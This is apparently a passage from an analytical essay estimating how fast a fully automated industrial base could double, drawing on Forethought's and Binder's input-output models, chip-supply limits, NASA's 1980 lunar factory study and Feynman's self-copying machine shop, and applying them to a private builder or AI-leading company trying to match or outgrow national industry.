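A builder who has to match a state's industry needs roughly six to sixteen doublings, depending on the starting base and the target. That would take six to sixteen years if each doubling took one year, or thirty to eighty if each took five. No fully automated industrial base exists yet, so researchers estimate its doubling time from the costs and output of ordinary factories. Most of their estimates fall between four months and two years.

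### Two rough estimates

Comparing what factories cost with what they produce gives a quick estimate of the doubling time. American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of capital and produces about $2.6 trillion a year. If all of that output could become new capital, the sector would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to double its capital. In Forethought's work on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Rose Hadshar start from this two-year figure and reduce it to about one year by assuming that AI supplies abundant mental work, such as planning and design, while physical technology stays the same.

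A few round-number assumptions, which are not Forethought's own, are enough to cut the doubling time from two years to one. The table uses the formula g = sA − d with full reinvestment.

| Change | Yearly output per $100 of capital | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: capital divided by output | $48 | – | 25 months |
| New capital goes to work at once | $48 | 0.48 | 17 months |
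| 8 percent of capital wears out each year | $48 | 0.40 | 21 months |
| Plants also run at night and at weekends (40 percent more output) | $67 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Better management (10 percent more output) | $74 | 0.66 | 13 months |

Compounding helps because machines finished in January can make more machines in February. Wear cancels almost half of that gain. The 8 percent annual rate of wear suits a mix of buildings, which lose 2 to 4 percent of their value a year, and equipment, which loses 10 to 20 percent. Most of the remaining reduction in doubling time comes from running the machines for longer hours, which requires workers who don't sleep but not better machines.

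The gain from management is the most debatable. Forethought estimates that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average and expects AI to bring the others much closer to them. Binder expects a much smaller gain. In American statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps because the rest reflect pricing, location and measurement errors. That comes to roughly a tenth more output, as in the table.

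Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked almost around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and earn back its price in 4.6 months. Forethought's figure is about five months. But a robot that makes robots also needs a building, machines and power, and their cost raises the estimate to one or two years.

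Figures for American manufacturing support that adjustment. The sector has about $415,000 of capital for each of its nearly 13 million workers. If each robot needed as much, a robot and its share of the factory would cost about $515,000, or two years of the robot's earnings. If the factory cost only $160,000 per robot, both would pay for themselves in one year.

Forethought then lowers the estimate again, because the estimate assumes that robots build everything from scratch and without help. People would help, and companies would convert existing factories before building new ones, by which time robots would probably be cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, but it reached only about 16,000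 robots in 2025. These reasons for a lower estimate are weaker for a private builder, which can convert only the factories it owns or can buy, and a secret project can't ask many people for help.

Forethought presents this as a rough note, and its estimates are inconsistent. The main text gives an expected doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix with the calculations concludes with "a few years". A builder with twelve doublings to go would need 12 years at one year per doubling, but 36 years at three.

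A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. Binder prices a mass-produced robot at $30,000, which it would earn back in six weeks, yet in his main calculations the economy around it still takes most of a year or longer to double. Robots cost much less than the buildings, machine tools and power stations that an automated factory also relies on. Estimating how fast those can multiply requires a fuller account of what each industry needs.

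### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Binder builds that account in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starting from the 398-industry version of the American input-output table for 2017. The table shows how many dollars of one good an industry uses up to make a dollar of another, such as steel for cars or electricity for steel.

Factories also need durable goods, so Binder adds the buildings and equipment used to produce each dollar of yearly output. Government accounts divide these assets into about 60 types, and he assigns each type to the industry that makes it. He also counts the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on as part of its capital, which raises the total in the model from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. Another table shows what each industry has to buy every year to replace assets as they wear out.

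He then replaces the human workers in the model with two industries. One makes robot bodies, using a mix of inputs like that of machinery, electronics and car makers, and the other runs data centres. A $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, each paid $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages takes roughly 10 cents' worth of robots. Data centres add about 5 cents. Physical jobs need both robots and computing, while office jobs need only computing.

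Binder sets household consumption and exports to zero. The economy can then do three things with any good: use it up in production, replace worn-out capital with it, or add it to the stock of capital. For all 400 industries together, this gives

> x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx is what they need for replacements, and Bx is their stock of capital. If every industry grows at the same rate g, they must install gBx of new capital each year. Only one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output above zero, and its g is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. This is the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who presented his model of a growing economy in 1932 and published it in 1937.

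### An example with two industries

The calculation is easy to follow in an imaginary economy that makes only energy and machines. Machines are its only capital, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Energy industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines needed as capital | $2.00 | $1.00 |

Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year and uses $40 of energy to do so. The energy industry uses $10 of its own output, so it has to produce $50. That takes $100 of machines, and the machine industry needs another $100, so the economy has $200 of capital. Of the $100 of new machines made each year, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. The growth rate is 80/200 = 0.40 per year, and the economy doubles every 21 months.

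The mix of industries matters as much as their efficiency. If the same economy had $180 of its machines in the energy industry and only $20 in machine building, it would make $20 of machines a year. That would only replace what wears out, so the economy would not grow, and most of its power stations would sit idle. Binder finds a milder form of this problem in the United States, where machinery is 1.1 percent of output but would be 17.1 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. An economy with the wrong mix therefore grows more slowly at first, while it builds the industries it lacks.

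The example can include robots as additional capital. If replacing the workers takes $10 of robots, which the machine industry makes, the economy needs $210 of capital and its growth rate falls from 0.40 to 0.38. If robots cost ten times as much, the economy needs $300 of capital and the rate falls to 0.23.

### What the American tables give

The results from the real tables change with the price of robots in much the same way. Binder calculates the rate for four levels of plant use: today's level, full capacity within present shifts, emergency running (around the clock with realistic stops for repairs), and a theoretical maximum in which nothing ever stops.

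| How much the plants run | Labour is free | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency running | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

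Binder's central rates are therefore 0.56 a year at today's running hours and 0.79 with emergency running. He expects a robot economy to do somewhat better than the emergency case, since robots could repair machines and change tools faster than people. These rates all leave out the time it takes to build a factory, which would lower them.

In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by two-fifths at today's running hours. Each doubling then takes ten months longer, which adds ten years over twelve doublings. Yet he writes in his later article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

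The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables, which give 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, and France reached 0.68. Britain and Ireland were higher, but he sets them aside because of faulty data and, in Ireland's case, the profits that multinationals book there. He could not find reliable tables for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

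Scarce minerals would make little difference. Mines need more equipment per tonne as the best ores run out, but Binder puts the loss from this at about 0.02 a year. Oil and gas matter more. If they needed five times as much capital, the rate with emergency running would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. But these effects arise when a whole economy grows several times larger. A private builder with a thousandth of a country's industry would barely affect the price of oil, so it would not face these effects until its industry was nearly as large as the country's.

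### Leaner ways to produce

The methods of 2017 suit a country where workers are expensive and capital is cheap, but an automated builder would face the opposite. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow with methods that companies already use or used in the past. He estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The simplest saving for a company without human staff is to eliminate offices, canteens, payroll departments and driver's cabs. In a version of the model that already allows for construction time, this raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Better management raises it slightly more.

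A builder can also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If an economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. For most of those years the machine contributes almost nothing to total output, so the money spent on making it last would have been better spent on a second machine.

Cheap labour also makes it economical to use more labour and fewer labour-saving machines. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8 percent of the present wage. With all four changes together, the rate reaches about 1.3, or 1.4 on more optimistic assumptions about short-lived equipment.

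Old statistics give another way to measure the value of cheap labour. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery than it does now, and with free labour it could have reached a growth rate more than twice the present one. Binder identified 97 goods comparable across the decades, and his model used the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a modern one with five if the workers are robots and the old mill ties up less capital. The growth rate is 1.12 with only the most comparable goods and no spending on human staff, and 1.7 to 1.8 with all 97 goods, better management and short-lived equipment.

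Binder is most confident in the savings from removing offices and other facilities for human staff. He warns against taking the figures for replacing machinery with cheap labour too seriously, because the underlying research measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, not to a fall of more than 90 percent. He also doubts whether builders could reach the upper limits he uses for cheaper equipment. The AI model Claude estimated those limits for each type of equipment, without measurements. A reader who accepts only the best-supported steps gets a rate of about 0.9 to 1.1, or a doubling every seven to ten months.

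### Why the slowest essential input sets a limit

In the two-industry example, suppose engineers found a way to build machines with no capital. The economy would then need only the $100 of machines in its energy industry. Of the $100 of new machines built each year, $10 would replace worn-out ones and $90 would add to the stock, so the growth rate would be 0.90. No further improvement in machine building could raise it, because new machines take energy to make and the energy industry cannot expand any faster.

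Energy payback time expresses this limit. It is the time that a power source needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. In the fourth part of his series, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its payback time is ten days. Even if every joule went into new panels, a fleet of them could add only a tenth to its size each day. In general,

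> g ≤ 1 / payback time

so an economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days, however good its factories are.

The same reasoning applies to every essential input. Building steelworks takes steel, and machine tools are used to make other machine tools, so each industry has a payback time in terms of its own product. Binder calculates these times for an economy with emergency running and no spending on human staff, first with today's energy sources and then with solar panels replacing all fossil fuels.

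| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's energy sources, no single industry comes close to determining the growth rate by itself. Each could copy its own capital within weeks if it did only that, but it also has to supply all the others. The economy as a whole grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, which doubles it in about seven months. Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5 a year.

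The limit is much tighter with solar power. Its payback time of 19 months caps growth at 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48, doubling every 17 months. Storage could slow growth further. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates 0.45 for solar power with four hours of batteries at the prices expected for 2030. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Nuclear power allows slightly faster growth, at 0.50. A builder who cared only about speed would burn gas or coal for as long as the government allowed.

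Better solar equipment might remove the limit. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder, with Claude's help, sketches a system of thin panels, storage and power lines that only has to last a year. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission, its energy payback time is about ten days. He finds that the system could double every ten days to a month, after allowing for transport delays and the factories that make the equipment. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces on a large scale. Binder is also less sure about robots and chips, whose long supply chains he finds harder to analyse from basic physics. They might then become the slowest part to double.

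A small private base can avoid the energy limit for a time by buying electricity from the grid. It has to build its own power stations only when it needs more than utilities can or will sell.

### Are chips the real limit?

Computing has the shortest payback time in Binder's table, but many people who follow AI expect chips to be the main obstacle. A LessWrong commenter on the first post doubted that output of the most advanced chips could double every year with current technology. Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chip plants are only a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If they take longer to build than other plants, the builder can compensate by starting more of them. The commenter still questioned whether extra spending could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and thought chips might limit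 growth after the fourth doubling, if not from the start. Binder acknowledged that his tables might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a broader industry.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States, makes a more detailed case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. An advanced plant takes two to four years to build. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. Silicon wafers then spend months passing through thousands of steps. Engineers have to run batch after batch to discover why some chips fail, which has usually taken one to two years at the most advanced plants.

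The engineer argues that AI can speed up the analysis of the failures but not the movement of wafers through the plant. Robots would help even less, because chip plants already run almost without people except for repairs. The engineer expects AGI and humanoid robots together to raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five, far more slowly than the yearly doubling in Binder's model.

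This forecast covers only the next two to three years, and the engineer calls the size of the effect a guess. Few plants started after AGI arrives could open within that time, so the forecast is of little use for estimating a buildup that lasts a decade. Still, it draws attention to the years a chip plant's staff spend learning to run it. Input-output tables record what the plant owns and buys but leave out this learning time.

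Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find a different obstacle, a shortage of skilled people, but think a significant expansion is still possible over the next decade. A fully automated industry would not have this shortage, so their finding matters mainly for a builder who still depends on human engineers.

A private builder with large data centres may not need many new advanced chips for a long time. On the central estimate, $100 billion of servers could replace some 30 million workers. A company with that many servers could match all of American manufacturing without buying another AI chip, as long as the servers kept working, though it would still need simpler chips for motors and sensors. But if AI needed a thousand times as much computing per worker, the same servers would replace only 30,000 people, and the supply of chips would limit growth almost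 from the beginning. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a great deal, though he expects them to fall quickly.

### Do national tables apply to a private base?

Binder's figures describe an entire country with every kind of industry. They apply to a small base only because output is proportional to capital in his equation. But by an engineers' rule of thumb, the cost of a processing plant rises with about the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant a tenth of the size costs about a quarter as much, or two and a half times as much per tonne of capacity.

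This could be a serious handicap for a small seed. If every plant in the two-industry example needed two and a half times as much capital, the economy would have $500 of machines behind each $100 of yearly output. Replacing worn machines would take $50 of that output, the growth rate would be 0.10 a year, and a doubling would take seven years instead of 21 months. The handicap would shrink as the base grew and could build larger plants. It is much smaller in assembly and machining, where a workshop can add more machines of the same kind.

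A small builder has one advantage over a country because it can buy what it makes badly. If the machine industry in the example bought its $40 of energy from outside and paid with $40 of its machines, it would need only $100 of capital. After replacing $10 of worn-out machines, it would have $50 of machines left to add to its capital, so its growth rate would be 0.50 rather than 0.40. Binder's model cannot show this gain because it allows no trade. Relying on a supplier would make the builder less secure, since the supplier can stop deliveries.

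Carl Feynman, an engineer, thinks a self-reproducing base could be as small as a workshop. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* starts from the old observation that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time. In it, he proposes an "Autofac" in which AI does the machinist's job, and which makes custom parts for customers when it isn't copying itself. In a comment on Binder's series, Feynman puts the doubling time of a shop with human staff at about a year. He thinks it could double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller and it ran without people, because most machining processes speed up as they shrink. But the shop would buy its steel and electricity, and others would have to double the rest of the industrial base.

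### Is the fastest rate a forecast?

The von Neumann rate is the fastest an economy can grow with given methods, assuming the right mix of industries, full reinvestment and no failed projects. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

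Binder argues that it is likely because competition would make restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another, and if the United States held back, China might not. Even if both stopped, some other country would be tempted, and "someone would say yes." This argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't use input-output tables, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

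A private builder who wants power already has the incentive, so the main uncertainty in that case is how close a real project could get to the maximum growth rate. Some plants would fail and some parts would arrive late. If these problems halved the growth rate, each doubling would take twice as long.

Most economists expect growth far slower than a yearly doubling. They think AI will add a few percentage points at best, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Binder says they usually get this result by ruling out full automation. His example is a well-known analysis by a Nobel laureate that put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1 percent over ten years. Binder thinks the analysis essentially froze the technology at its 2023 level. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he treats a forecast of slow growth as a forecast that full automation won't happen. He accepts that this may be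 right, but considers it a claim about technology rather than economics.

Economists' models partly support this reading. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, basic growth models predict that growth will accelerate if machines replace all human labour, because a larger economy also produces more new ideas. Other bottlenecks, which the models leave out, could plausibly be holding growth down too, according to the same review. The Foundation for American Innovation objects more specifically to the role of ideas, arguing that research productivity is falling sharply, so each new discovery takes more effort than the last.

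Binder's yearly doubling comes from building more of the same machines and would continue if research stopped entirely. Falling research productivity is therefore not a problem for his forecast, though it is for forecasts in which growth keeps speeding up. His figure also doesn't require AI to replace every worker, including doctors and lawyers, because the growth rate depends mainly on mines, power stations, building sites and factories. It does require robots that can eventually do physical work such as repairing a blast furnace.

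## How long would the whole climb take?

The length of the whole climb is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The table includes a column for a one-month doubling time, which appears in the boldest scenarios but is much shorter than any estimate for a whole industrial base with present technology.

| Doublings | Roughly the gap between | Two years each | One year each | Six months each | One month each |
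|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100 billion and US manufacturing | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| 9 | $10 billion and US manufacturing | 18 years | 9 years | 4.5 years | 9 months |
| 12 | $1 billion and US manufacturing | 24 years | 12 years | 6 years | 12 months |
| 15 | $1 billion and all US capital except housing | 30 years | 15 years | 7.5 years | 15 months |

The one-year column deserves the most weight, since Forethought and Binder both estimate about one doubling a year for a fully automated economy that uses today's machines. At that pace, a builder with $10 billion needs nine years to match American manufacturing. That is longer than two presidential terms, so a president who protected the project would leave office before it caught up. With the leaner methods that Binder describes, a doubling might take six months and the whole climb 4.5 years, slightly more than one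 term.

These times hold only if the doubling time stays constant and the state doesn't grow, and they don't include the time needed to develop the seed. If that takes three years, every entry in the table rises by that much. This makes little difference to an 18-year climb, but a nine-month climb becomes almost four years.

### One company against the whole world

In a scenario for Forethought, Davidson tests whether a single company could outgrow every country if its capital doubled nine times in nine months. The company has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and has to own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival catches up. At $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, buying as much as everyone else owns would take 400 years. Davidson therefore makes an assumption he calls generous, that the company acquires $1 trillion of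 capital and still has nine months of its lead left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion.

Everyone else has about $400 trillion of capital. Forethought gets this very rough estimate by multiplying a world GDP of about $100 trillion by four, the assumed ratio of capital to yearly output. Even if the true figure were $800 trillion, the company would need only one more month.

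The doubling time matters far more. Davidson estimates that it would be about a year immediately after AGI, and he would bet against monthly doublings at that stage. At one doubling a year, the company would pass $400 trillion after 8.6 years instead of 8.6 months, and it would have to keep its monopoly all that time. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller seeds.

| Seed | Doublings to $400 trillion | At one month each | At one year each | Doubling time needed to finish in nine months |
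|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 8.6 years | 32 days |
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 10.6 months | 10.6 years | 26 days |
| $10 billion | 15.3 | 15.3 months | 15.3 years | 18 days |

A $10 billion seed is a hundredth the size of Davidson's, but the climb from it takes less than twice as long. To finish in the same nine months, the smaller company would have to double its capital every 18 days instead of every 32.

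Even one doubling a month would require a growth rate g of 8.3 a year, so every $100 of capital would have to produce about $830 of additional capital annually, after replacing whatever wore out. American manufacturing makes about $48 of goods a year from $100 of capital. The company's factories would therefore have to produce at least 17 times as much per dollar of capital. Running the same machines at night could not achieve that, so the factories would need new physical technology.

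Davidson later became somewhat more optimistic about such technology. A reader's question in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's article prompted him to add a note to the article saying that he had considered the wrong level of AI. He now thinks the relevant level is what the company would have just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. He told the reader that the time should be counted from when the explosion fizzles out, because a rival who caught up after that would have AI of about the same quality. By then the company would have much better AI than when the explosion began and would have had more time for experiments with robots, so monthly doubling would be more plausible.

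In the same discussion, Davidson described what might be the most plausible version, in which a group has a lead of about six months, spends about $250 billion on physical capital, and builds robots that double in about a month at first and then faster. The speedup is essential, because six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, only 4 percent of the $400 trillion everyone else has. To pass $400 trillion within six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against this scenario, and he finds it hard to know whether physical capital could double in less than three months so soon after a software explosion.

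But $16 trillion is about three times the capital of American manufacturing. A company that started with $250 billion and grew at this pace would match that capital after about four and a half months, even though it would fail to outgrow the world. At one doubling a year, it would take about four and a half years. Davidson's doubts about a company outgrowing the world are therefore not a reason to rule out a company matching one state's industry.

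The faster a base doubles, the more growth it also loses to a fixed delay. If ASML refused to cooperate, for example, Davidson expects the company would lose many months by going to ASML's suppliers and building its own chip-printing machines. A six-month delay sets back a base that doubles yearly by half a doubling. If the base would otherwise have doubled every month, and it cannot grow at all without the machines, the same delay sets it back six doublings and leaves it at one sixty-fourth of its intended size.

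### Money that arrives year by year

So far the builder has received the whole seed at once. A company is more likely to pay for factories out of its yearly income, and Binder has a simple model for this case. An automated sector starts with nothing, reinvests all its output, and receives a steady flow of machines and materials from the ordinary economy. If K is the sector's capital and F is the value of the yearly flow, then

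> dK/dt = gK + F

The first term is the sector's own growth, at the von Neumann rate that Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The second is what outsiders add.

The equation becomes easy to solve if one adds the constant F/g to K. The sum K + F/g grows by gK + F a year, which is exactly g times its own size, so it grows exponentially. Since K is zero at the start, the sum starts at F/g. After t years it has reached (F/g)e^(gt), and subtracting the constant again gives

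> K = (F/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

A base that started with a seed of F/g and received nothing afterwards would grow to (F/g)e^(gt). The two bases differ only by F/g, which soon becomes negligible. A steady flow F is therefore worth a one-off seed of F/g, however long the payments continue. If the base doubles once a year, g is 0.693 and the flow is worth 1.44 years of payments.

Twenty years of payments are worth only a little more than one year's because later payments have less time to grow. A billion dollars invested at the start grows to $1,024 billion after ten doublings, while a billion that arrives at that point adds only $1 billion.

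The next table applies the formula to American manufacturing, with $5.4 trillion of capital, and assumes one doubling a year.

| Yearly flow | One-off seed of equal value | Years to parity | Total paid by then | Years to parity if the builder had that total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 11.9 | $12 billion | 8.8 |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | 8.6 | $86 billion | 6.0 |
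| $100 billion | $144 billion | 5.3 | $526 billion | 3.4 |

A builder who can borrow against future income and spend the money immediately therefore saves two to three years.

For the same reason, anyone who wants to stop the builder by cutting off its money has to act early. Half of the payments' total value comes from those made during the first doubling time. If the payments stopped at the end of that period, the builder would reach parity only one doubling time later than planned. If they stopped after three doubling times, the delay would be about a fifth of a doubling time. This applies only to a base that can make everything it needs. A base that still buys its chips outside remains vulnerable to an embargo at any size.

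Binder uses the model to estimate when the automated sector would produce as much as the entire existing American economy. The United States has a GDP of roughly $30 trillion and puts about 13 percent of it, or $3.9 trillion a year, into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of this investment went to the automated sector, the sector's output would match that of the existing economy after about five years. If the sector received only 0.1 percent of GDP, or about $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve years.

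The two results are easy to check. The time to parity in this model is

> t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gT/F)

where T is the capital that the automated sector needs to match the economy. With round assumptions of 0.6 for g and three years of GDP for T, the answers are 4.5 and 12.5 years, close to Binder's. The smaller flow is a 130th of the larger one, or seven doublings less, and a doubling takes about 14 months at this rate. The difference should therefore be about eight years, as it is.

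The five-year figure is best read as a lower limit. Binder treats the existing economy as constant, but the 13 percent includes the replacement of worn-out roads, houses and machines. If all of it went to the automated sector, the rest of the economy would gradually deteriorate. American industry also makes too little of the right machinery at present to supply $3.9 trillion worth a year.

Neither problem much affects the smaller flow of thirty billion dollars a year, which is the more relevant case for a private builder. That is about a seventh of what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026. If the growth rate is about 0.6, a company of Alphabet's size could match the output of the American economy in a little over a decade without ever devoting most of its budget to the project.

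### A seed of a hundred tons

If starting with far less than $1 billion adds only a few years, the builder might do so, provided the seed could still copy itself. In the summer of 1980, NASA sponsored a study of such a seed. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's design for a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories from lunar soil. Robots would dig up the soil, and a chemical plant would extract metals and other materials from it. Other machines would cast, finish and assemble the parts, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts of power.

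The factory would make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough to copy itself. The team assumed both the mass and the copying time. About four Apollo missions could have carried 100 tons to the Moon, and some of the equipment was already close to its minimum practical size. The team then estimated how much machinery such a factory would need. Those estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tons, so the assumed mass is at least consistent with them. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle.

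According to the study's text, the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years. After 18 years it could exceed four billion tons a year, about the industrial output of all humanity. But these are working years, and in the study's growth table each one equals two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon has no sunlight for half of each month. The growth would therefore take 20 and 36 calendar years, respectively.

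Both figures also belong to the faster of two growth patterns. In the slower one, each factory builds its own copy, and the total doubles once per working year. In the faster one, all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so new capital becomes productive almost at once. The total then grows by a factor of about 2.7 per working year, doubling every 8.3 working months instead of every twelve. After 18 working years, the faster pattern produces 3.7 billion tons a year and the slower one 13 million.

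The design gives a rough idea of how long a very small seed would take to match a country's output. The United States makes 80 million tonnes of steel a year, which is 19.6 doublings above an output of 100 tons a year. Those doublings would take 39 calendar years with the slower pattern and 27 with the faster one, not counting the time to unpack the seed. On Earth, with power around the clock, they might take half as long.

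It is harder to tell whether 100 tons is enough for a complete seed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team wanted the factory to make all its own materials, parts and energy. This included 1980-era chips, for which the designers allowed a seven-ton plant. Just one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines now weighs more than the entire lunar seed, so a modern version would have to be much larger or use older electronics.

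Completeness also requires much more raw material. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that for each ton of new machinery, the factory would have to process 45 tons of lunar soil if the design uses only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 tons if it uses the 84 elements that American industry uses. Obtaining about 90 percent of the materials takes only 2 to 14 tons of soil. They therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to send the last 5 to 10 percent, which they call "vitamin parts," from Earth. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

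A rival design relied on such supplies to double much faster. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar plant that would copy itself in 90 days, using about four tons of specialised or labour-intensive parts from Earth for each copy. Seven doublings would produce 128 plants in 21 months. To keep up this pace, deliveries from Earth would also have to double every 90 days, reaching 256 tons for the seventh doubling.

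Even the slower of these schemes would be much faster than a factory that never copied itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts an earlier calculation by NASA's Telefactors Working Group of how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that made nothing but solar cells would need 6,000 years. If the plant could double itself once a year, the quickest plan would be to double it twelve times and then make solar cells for about a year and a half, for a total of less than 14 years.

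### A machine shop in a cubic metre

Feynman's Autofac, the self-copying machine shop he proposed on LessWrong, would be far smaller still. It would be a metal shed about a metre wide, deep and high, full of robot arms and small machine tools and weighing about 50 kilograms. At five weeks per copy, he expects one machine to become a thousand in a year and a billion after two more years. He estimates that a billion would equal about a third of the world's industrial capacity.

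His multiplication is correct, but the five-week doubling time is doubtful. Doubling every five weeks gives about ten doublings a year. Starting from one machine, ten doublings produce 1,024 machines, and thirty produce just over a billion.

Feynman starts from the year that a machinist would need to build another ordinary shop. To get this figure, he takes the price of all the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as wages. A professional machinist whom he asked agreed with the result. He then makes three adjustments:

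- Machine tools a fifth of the normal size finish in a fifth of the time, because they move at the same speed over shorter distances.
- A robot works about four times as many hours as a person.
- A robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

Together these give 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year.

Five weeks is a conceivable time for copying the tools alone, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a payback time of 29 days for machine tools. But in the same calculation, the whole economy takes about seven months to double. The Autofac can copy itself faster than that only because others supply its steel, its electricity, and a "starter pack" of about one kilogram containing the electronics and other parts it can't make.

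At first this hardly matters. A thousand Autofacs weigh 50 tonnes and use three megawatts, which ordinary suppliers could easily provide for. A billion, at three kilowatts each, would need about 26,000 terawatt-hours a year, six times what the United States generates. Half of that generating capacity and half a billion starter packs would have to be added during the last five weeks. The world's phone makers ship roughly 1.2 billion phones a year, or about 120 million in five weeks, so suppliers would have to deliver starter packs four times as fast as the entire phone industry ships phones.

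Steel would be less of a problem. A billion machines would contain only about 50 million tonnes of it, well under a year of American production, although the last doubling would require steel at more than three times the rate America produces it.

Feynman plans for the Autofacs to build their own wind turbines and steel mills. Once they have to do this, the relevant doubling time is that of a whole industrial base rather than a machine shop. If that is seven months, thirty doublings take 17.5 years instead of three. If it is one year, they take thirty years. Some of his readers also thought he underestimated how much work goes into the starter pack. One of them thought a version with bought-in electronics was already feasible, but not competitive with ordinary factories. Feynman expects building the first one to be a large project that takes many years.

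If his five-week doubling time held throughout, however, a single 50-kilogram machine would become a billion machines in three years. A builder who started with $10 billion and doubled it every six months would need 4.5 years to match American manufacturing.

### A faster doubling or a larger seed?

The time to parity is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Halving the doubling time therefore halves the length of the climb, while starting with a seed ten times as large always saves 3.3 doublings. The two changes save the same amount of time when the target is exactly 100 times the seed, a gap of 6.6 doublings. For larger gaps, halving the doubling time saves more.

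The following times are for a builder who wants to match American manufacturing and initially doubles once a year.

| Seed | Time to parity | With a seed ten times as large | With half the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.4 years | 9.1 years | 6.2 years |
| $10 billion | 9.1 years | 5.8 years | 4.5 years |
| $100 billion | 5.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |

Only the builder with $100 billion would do better with ten times the money, because its gap is just 54-fold. (It would need a trillion dollars, which may be harder to find than a faster method.)

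Halving the doubling time shortens the climb as much as multiplying the seed by the square root of the gap. For a builder with $1 billion, the gap to American manufacturing is 5,400-fold and its square root is 73, so halving the doubling time is worth as much as another $72 billion. For a builder with $100 billion, it is worth as much as making the seed about seven times as large.

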